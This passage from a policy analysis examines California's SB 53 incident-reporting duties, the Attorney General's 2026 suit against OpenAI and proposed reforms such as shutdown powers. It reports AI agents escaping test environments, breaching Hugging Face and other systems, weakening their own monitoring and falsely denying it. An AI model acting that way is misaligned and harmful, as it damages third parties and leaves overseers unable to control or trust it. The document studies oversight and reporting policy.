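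| Incident | Was it a critical safety incident? | Known physical danger | Who found out, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website, May 2026 | No, according to Mission Local | None | The public, when Reuters reported it months later |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal, June 2026 | Probably not | None | The Australian government, in September |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, July 2026 | Cal OES says no, but the deception makes this debatable | None | Hugging Face detected it. OpenAI told the public on 21 July and the authorities on an unknown date |
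| OpenAI agents weaken its monitoring, disclosed in October 2026 | Possibly, if the false denial helped the agent avoid monitoring and showed materially increased catastrophic risk | None | The public, on 20 October |
| Anthropic and Meta models enter other organisations' systems | No, according to Mission Local | None | The public, some time after the Hugging Face disclosure |

The false denial shows how much the deception clause leaves to the company's judgment. An agent that switches off monitoring and lies about it has done roughly what the drafters seem to have feared. But if the company decides that the agent was only being too persistent, it can conclude that the risk of catastrophe hasn't increased, and nobody outside the company will see the evidence. Cal OES could help by publishing an example or two of deception it considers reportable.

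The table also suggests that the people affected can't count on the developer to notice an incident first. Hugging Face found the intruders before OpenAI knew whose they were. KQED also points out that California requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach but doesn't require similar public disclosure from the company whose model did the hacking.

### The Attorney General's suit against OpenAI

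Officials outside California reacted first, when a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security of its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

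Bonta sued on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's statement, the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), which cites the complaint, names the defendants as OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state makes two claims:

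- that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices;
- that it created a public nuisance.

The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of profits, an end to the alleged nuisance, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

OpenAI accepts that its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the state's complaint, about 1,200 agents took part in a message board, and around 700 of them joined the attack, taking some 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days. The outside investigators also found about 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack.

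The dispute is mainly about what OpenAI knew and what it should have done. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI itself told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. The state wrote "at least 80" in its press release. The complaint may be using "lost control" more loosely than OpenAI would.

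By then 27 incidents were public. If all 27 are among the 80 or so, more than 50 were still not public. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes the whole group as undisclosed, but that can't be right, because it includes the Hugging Face breach, which had been disclosed. Nothing published shows that OpenAI reported any of the 27 public incidents to Cal OES as a critical safety incident.

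It is also unclear whom OpenAI told in private. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" about selected incidents. So OpenAI had written to somebody outside the company about some incidents, possibly the organisations affected, the police or business partners. The state alleges that OpenAI still hasn't disclosed every incident it knows about, and *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta repeated the criticism about missing detail at his press conference.

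OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company took the problem seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing.

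### Does the suit rely on SB 53?

The complaint doesn't appear to include a claim under SB 53. Press accounts list only the nuisance and unfair competition claims. The penalty of $2,500 per violation is the standard amount under the Unfair Competition Law, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. The defendants also don't include OpenAI OpCo LLC, the entity responsible for complying with SB 53 under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

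The complaint could still cite SB 53 in support of its claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. The allegation about monitoring resembles a breach of SB 53's requirement that a large developer comply with its own published safety framework. To rely on that requirement, the state might have to show that the Preparedness Framework is part of what OpenAI published to satisfy the act.

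The older laws suit this case better than SB 53, which doesn't forbid unsafe testing. Under SB 53, a company could lose control of its agents 80 times without having to report any of the incidents. A nuisance claim doesn't require an injury, and both older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change its practices.

The penalties would total $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants. The claim that OpenAI misled the public could bring far larger penalties, because California courts can count a misleading statement once for every person it reached.

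### Penalties for a missed notice

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident as the law requires faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty. The law firm O'Melveny also reads the penalties as applying to large frontier developers. A smaller developer must give the same 24-hour notice but faces no penalty under SB 53 for failing to do so.

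The Attorney General could probably sue a smaller company under the Unfair Competition Law by treating the missed notice as an unlawful business practice. SB 53 supports this by stating that it doesn't limit remedies under existing law. District attorneys can also bring unfair competition cases, though a company would object that the Legislature gave enforcement of SB 53 to the Attorney General alone.

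Even a large developer could argue that the penalty covers only the 15-day report, not the 24-hour notice. The penalty clause applies to a company that "fails to report an incident", but the 24-hour rule requires it to "disclose" one, and the act uses "report" for the filing with Cal OES. The argument would probably fail, because the clause refers to the whole section, which contains both duties, and because it would be strange for the Legislature to punish a late filing but not a failure to warn people in danger.

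A million-dollar penalty is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be subject to it. Missing both the notice and the 15-day report might count as two violations, but even two penalties wouldn't worry a large company much. Lawsuits by victims might, because California courts can presume that someone was negligent if they broke a safety law and this caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. If a family could show that timely notice would have saved a patient, it might recover far more than the state could collect in penalties.

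### How would a missed notice come to light?

The Attorney General might never enforce the duty. Proving a violation would require showing that the developer knew people were in imminent danger, when it found out, and that it did not tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The developer holds most of that evidence.

Victims usually can't show when a developer learned of an incident. In the hypothetical Fresno case, the hospital knew its computers had failed and a patient had died, but it didn't know when an engineer in San Francisco recognised the hospital's name in a log.

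An investigator also can't easily confirm with the agencies that nobody received the notice, because it could have gone to any of hundreds of police departments, sheriffs and health officers, or to the FBI. It is simpler to ask the developer whom it called. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to keep a record of the call, but a developer that had called would be eager to prove it.

The 15-day report could give the state its first clue that a developer missed the 24-hour deadline. If a developer reports that an agent disabled patient monitors on 3 June, someone at Cal OES might ask whether the developer also gave the 24-hour notice. But Cal OES has no express duty to ask, and a developer that missed the first deadline has a reason not to file the later report.

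Outside investigators can help only if the company gives them access. METR and Redwood Research had unusual access to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, but Mission Local reports that their work covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated or responded to the problem. The main questions in a case about a missed notice would be what the company knew and when it acted.

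The Attorney General can demand internal records, but slowly. Bonta served his subpoena about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and when he sued almost seven weeks later, he was still complaining about the answers. This process is too slow to protect anyone, though it can still be used to punish a company.

Outsiders can't see when a company fails to report an incident, but anyone can check its website for a document the act requires it to publish. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 by releasing new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

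### What employees may disclose

That leaves employees as the most likely source. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority that the company has broken the act. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe it, and doesn't have to show that anyone is still in danger. The same protection applies to telling a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It would cover a report of a missed 24-hour notice, and the company can't forbid such a report by contract.

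A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include the engineer who monitors dangerous accounts, but perhaps not the salesperson who took the hospital's call. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. The definition mentions only employees, so it seems to leave out contractors and outside evaluators.

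California's general whistleblower law fills much of this gap, and SB 53 leaves it intact. The general law protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law to a government or law enforcement agency. The salesperson could rely on it when reporting a missed notice to the Attorney General. A covered employee could rely on it when reporting to Cal OES, which isn't on SB 53's own list of recipients. Neither law clearly protects someone who goes to a newspaper.

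Both laws work better once the deadline has passed. Suppose that ten hours in, the engineer thinks her company should call the police, but her manager wants to wait for the lawyers. The company hasn't missed the deadline yet, so she can't report a missed notice. She would have to rely on SB 53's other ground, a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and an attack on one hospital might not be large enough to qualify. If it does, she is better protected calling the FBI than the local police, because SB 53 protects disclosures to a federal authority.

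Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee monthly updates on the investigation and share the concerns at least quarterly with directors and officers, except any the employee has accused. This process could expose a pattern of missed notices, but it is far too slow for a danger that is hours away.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and may recover legal fees. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about reports from covered employees. If an employee reports a missed notice, the public may learn of it from that publication before it learns of the incident from Cal OES.

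## What changes to the rule have been proposed or tried in other states?

California officials want companies to report more kinds of incident, within 48 hours instead of 15 days. They also want the state to be able to shut down a dangerous model. Their public summaries don't mention the 24-hour notice or who should receive it. New York gives developers 72 hours for an ordinary report, but it appears to have copied California's 24-hour rule, including letting the developer choose which authority to notify.

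### Newsom's order and the November report

In Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September 2026, the Governor of California gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to AI safety law. The agency had to consult Cal OES and national experts, and to judge whether at least four ideas were feasible and likely to work:

- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones at large developers;
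- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which independent auditors would keep testing;
- auditors based inside large developers' labs;
- independent checks of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file.

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down promptly. The bill also had a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to the Attorney General.

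The order's preamble mentions apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, but the definition change Newsom asked about concerns only loss of control. If the Legislature made only that change, a developer that found a user with a finished pathogen would probably still have no duty to notify anyone.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Its main recommendations on incidents and emergencies are that:

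- companies should report more safety incidents to government agencies, and critical ones within 48 hours;
- developers should write risk-containment protocols for shutting down their models, submit them to verification and demonstrate that they can carry out a shutdown;
- the state should have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The state would use the shutdown power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters story. The report also recommends protecting whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees, whom SB 53 seems to leave out.

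Neither that story nor the Governor of California's summary mentions the 24-hour notice, an agency to receive it or a duty to pass it on. But the proposed 48-hour deadline would indirectly fix part of the problem. In the invented Fresno case, the developer learned at 3 a.m. on Sunday that a patient had died. It now has 15 days to tell Cal OES, but the proposal would require it to do so by 3 a.m. on Tuesday. That is a big improvement, but still slow for the hospitals in Bakersfield and Reno whose passwords the agent had stolen.

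Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, criticizes California for not defining what emergency would trigger a shutdown. But the post relies on summaries, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, says the full report gives detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers. His comment appears in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), which draws on the Governor's press releases and so contains praise but no criticism.

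### What would make the recommendations law?

Newsom can't change SB 53's definitions, deadlines or penalties by executive order, because the Legislature set them by statute. To adopt the recommendations, the Legislature would have to amend the definition of a critical safety incident and the reporting section. A shutdown power would need a new provision on who may order a shutdown, on what evidence, and how a company can challenge the order.

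Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. He didn't name them, but *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) describes two related proposals. Senator Josh Becker wants to pace AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney wants safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom also said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before the bills pass. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work with the Legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

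An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Moses notes that a bill can take effect sooner if it has an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote. Newsom would prefer a special session. Under the state constitution, a law passed in a special session normally takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends, and it also needs a two-thirds vote to start at once. Wolffe's statement that a special session would let the laws take effect immediately is therefore a little too simple. Because a new Legislature takes its seats on 7 December, any decision to call a special session will probably fall to Becerra.

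### What does the Carnegie study say about triage?

The Carnegie study that Ziosi co-wrote calls SB 53 a "trust but verify" law. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The study includes triage, or how officials sort incident information by urgency and importance, among the early choices that matter.

The study focuses mainly on evidence for future policy, which suits the 15-day report. Cal OES would need a separate procedure for urgent notices, because a duty officer has only minutes to find out whether anyone is in danger and who can reach them.

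Its advisers included Mark Ghilarducci, a former director of Cal OES with long experience of emergencies. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and has welcomed the state's November report in that role.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The Legislature enacted those amendments in 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

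| | California now | California's November proposal | New York's 2025 bill | New York as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 48 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Government agencies, unnamed in the summaries | Attorney General and the state's homeland security and emergency services division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours, to an authority the developer chooses | No change announced | No separate rule | Appears to follow California |
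| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Probably more cases of lost control | Yes, with evidence of increased risk | Appears to follow California |

New York's 2025 bill, unlike SB 53, covered the theft or escape of model weights before anyone was hurt, if there was "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. New York seems to have dropped this coverage to avoid conflicting with California's rules, and so adopted California's weakest provision.

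The bill also specified how much a company has to know before the clock starts, which SB 53 leaves open. Its 72 hours started when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. When Hochul signed the act, her office described the deadline as running from when a company determines that an incident has occurred, which seems to give a company more time if its lawyers are still deciding whether one has.

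The Department of Financial Services already requires the banks and insurers it regulates to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, so it has staff who are used to reading hurried accounts of computer failures. But it can't send anyone to a hospital, and if New York copied California's 24-hour rule, a developer there would face the same problem of working out whom to call.

According to the Carnegie study, SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois too. The Illinois rules may still differ from California's on the deadline, who receives the notice, and what counts as an incident.

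OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI. Under the EU's code of practice for the largest models, developers report incidents to one European office, with deadlines that depend on the harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to ten for a death. But the brief notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

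### Naming one recipient in advance

The Legislature could name one office to take every urgent notice, so that AI companies wouldn't have to work out which agency to contact. The United States already does this for oil and chemical spills. A company calls the National Response Center, which the Coast Guard staffs at all hours, and the center alerts the agencies that need to respond.

California's State Warning Center could do the same job for AI incidents. It already operates day and night, so the main costs would be training, staff instructions and some on-call expert help. Developers would no longer have to guess whether to call the police or the health department about a danger, and Cal OES could rehearse with the people who would take the call.

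The best argument against a single recipient is that one bad decision by that recipient could stop a warning altogether, as happened with the Parkland call to the FBI's tip line. Going through a single recipient can also waste time when the developer already knows where the danger is.

Another problem is that states may require notice to different offices. If New York and California both let the developer choose whom to call, one call to the FBI may satisfy both laws. If each state names its own office, the developer must make two calls while its engineers are trying to stop an attack, and more if other states follow. The Legislature could reduce both problems by making the Warning Center the default and still accepting a direct call to a local or federal agency that can respond.

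### Copying every notice to Cal OES

The rule could require a developer that calls the Fresno police to tell Cal OES at the same time. This would take the developer a few minutes, and Cal OES would need someone to read the notice at night. But a warning about stolen passwords could then reach people who know how to alert other hospitals. A company also couldn't avoid telling the state by calling the danger imminent and arguing that it no longer owed the 15-day report.

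Companies will worry about leaks, because each additional office that receives the notice could lose or release it. The notice might contain an unpatched software flaw, a trade secret or a user's messages. That risk is a good reason to keep the copy short, but a weak reason not to send it. The Legislature could extend SB 53's public-records exemption to urgent notices held by any office that receives them. The copy could also leave out the user's messages unless Cal OES needed them to deal with the emergency.

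The proposed 48-hour report would serve much of the same purpose as a separate copy, so the Legislature might decide that the copy isn't worth requiring. In a fast cyberattack, though, the hours between the two could matter most.

### Acting on danger before anyone is hurt

The most valuable change would be to base the urgent notice on imminent danger alone, whether or not anyone has been injured. The developer would then have to report the pathogen in the freezer, and a stolen model that the thieves were about to use against a hospital.

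GovAI recommends mandatory reports of near misses, including those that happen in training, testing and internal use. The Hugging Face breach was a near miss by the time OpenAI understood it, since the danger was over and nobody had been hurt. Investigators could learn a lot from a report of it, but an urgent call to a police dispatcher would have served no purpose. Near misses fit better in the 48-hour report, and the urgent notice should cover danger that someone can still prevent.

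The main drawback is false alarms, which would burden both the police and the innocent people they might visit. The Legislature could limit them by requiring specific facts about a particular danger and penalising only an unreasonable failure to call. Some mistakes would remain, and they would affect users who had no say.

TechNet, a technology trade group, led opposition to a 2025 bill on AI systems that control critical infrastructure. After the bill's sponsors removed its incident reporting system, a California Assembly committee analysis found that the opponents' main concern appeared to be gone. SB 53's injury requirement also came from an effort to address opposition, so a proposal to remove it would probably renew that opposition.

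GovAI also suggests piloting a safe harbor, which would give companies some legal protection when they report early and candidly. It would help with urgent notices, which engineers have to give with incomplete facts, before the lawyers know what went wrong. But a company that ignored warnings for months could abuse it to escape a lawsuit by reporting the incident promptly. The protection should cover honest mistakes in the notice and leave the company liable for whatever caused the incident.

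### Saying what the notice must contain

A short list of required facts would help a dispatcher who doesn't know what a language model is. The strongest objection is that filling out a form would slow people down, and that a company's lawyers would delay the call until they had approved every line.

Under the federal Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, a company's first notice of a chemical release must include the substance, the estimated amount, the time, the known health risks, the precautions to take and a person to contact. The company has to supply these details only as far as it knows them, and only if collecting them doesn't delay the response. It must send a written follow-up later.

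SB 53 could use the same arrangement for the facts a responder needs first, such as the location and an engineer's phone number. This would add very little work for companies, since someone has to give most of these facts by phone anyway. Privacy advocates could fairly object to a rule that required a user's name or messages in every notice, so the list should include them only when a responder needs them.

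Developers can't report information they don't have, even on better forms, and OpenAI didn't at first recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face breach. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to tell whose agent did what, and clear rules on the data developers must keep. Identifying the agent's developer matters especially for the 24-hour notice, because a company that doesn't recognise its own agent won't know that it has to give notice.

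### Contact lists and drills

Governments can require extensive preparation for emergencies, as the United States does for nuclear plants. An American plant must be able to alert state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, and it takes part in a full exercise every two years. Plant staff and the officials they alert know one another and have practised the call.

AI companies need a much smaller system. Each large developer could give Cal OES a phone number that an engineer answers at night, and Cal OES could give developers one in return and test both a few times a year. The tests would show whether warnings get through, and the numbers would let officials check that a caller is genuine. Companies could also practise notifying the state during the shutdown demonstrations proposed in the November report.

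Drills with every possible recipient are harder to defend, because most will probably never receive a notice and their dispatchers already have too much to do. Lists of recipients also go out of date. So drills make most sense if the state first names a default recipient.

### Power to restrict a model

The November recommendations would let the state order a developer to shut down its model, which would address cases where an agency understands the danger but the company refuses to act. SB 1047 only required developers to be able to shut down their models.

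Mining law offers a useful precedent. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors stop a mine immediately if it endangered the public. The owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. A state AI law could similarly have a named official give the order and a judge review it soon afterwards.

The strongest objection to the power is that a mistake could do enormous damage. Businesses and hospitals may depend on the same model, and an official working from a few hours of evidence might shut it down to protect them from a danger they don't face. Bureau of AI sensibly advises organisations to test in advance how long a shutdown takes and what else it would break. An order should also start with the smallest step likely to work, such as suspending one customer or blocking access to one tool.

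Even a correct order might not stop the harm. If thieves are running a stolen copy abroad, switching off the company's service won't affect them. In the Fresno case, the engineer suspended the account in minutes, but the scripts kept running. Such orders would be most useful against a company that is unwilling to act and still controls the dangerous copies, and nobody knows how common this will be.

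A California order that stopped a model everywhere would also affect people in other states, and a company would probably argue that this violates the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce. The US Supreme Court left states some room in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork sold in the state, even though those rules affected farms elsewhere. An order limited to users in California would be easier to defend, but it would not stop an agent working for a customer in Nevada from continuing to attack targets in California.

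### Could federal law override all this?

Companies have a fair point about conflicting state rules. An engineer handling an emergency shouldn't have to compare several definitions of an incident, and the public gains little when she does. States could agree on a common form, or accept a notice already given to another state or a federal agency.

Federal action is a bigger uncertainty. Moses warns that binding safety requirements would meet federal resistance, because the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force targets California's laws among others. To block a state law, the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Congress could override state AI laws directly.

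Two federal proposals from November 2026 might leave the states more room. Bureau of AI describes an outline of the SAFE AI Act that would require incident reporting and allow targeted emergency action against models posing a serious and immediate danger. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, calls it a floor that states can build on. An updated FRONTIER Act would also set a federal floor. It would include broader incident reporting, covering deception and critical infrastructure, and civil penalties connected with near misses. If Congress passed either as a floor, California could keep its 24-hour notice, though developers might also have to report to a federal office. If Congress passed a ceiling instead, the state could lose the notice and the rest of the section.

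The shutdown power is the most open to challenge of these ideas because it would let one state interrupt a national service. A published phone number and voluntary drills are the least open to challenge because they don't require companies to do anything. California could start on both without waiting for Congress or the state Legislature.
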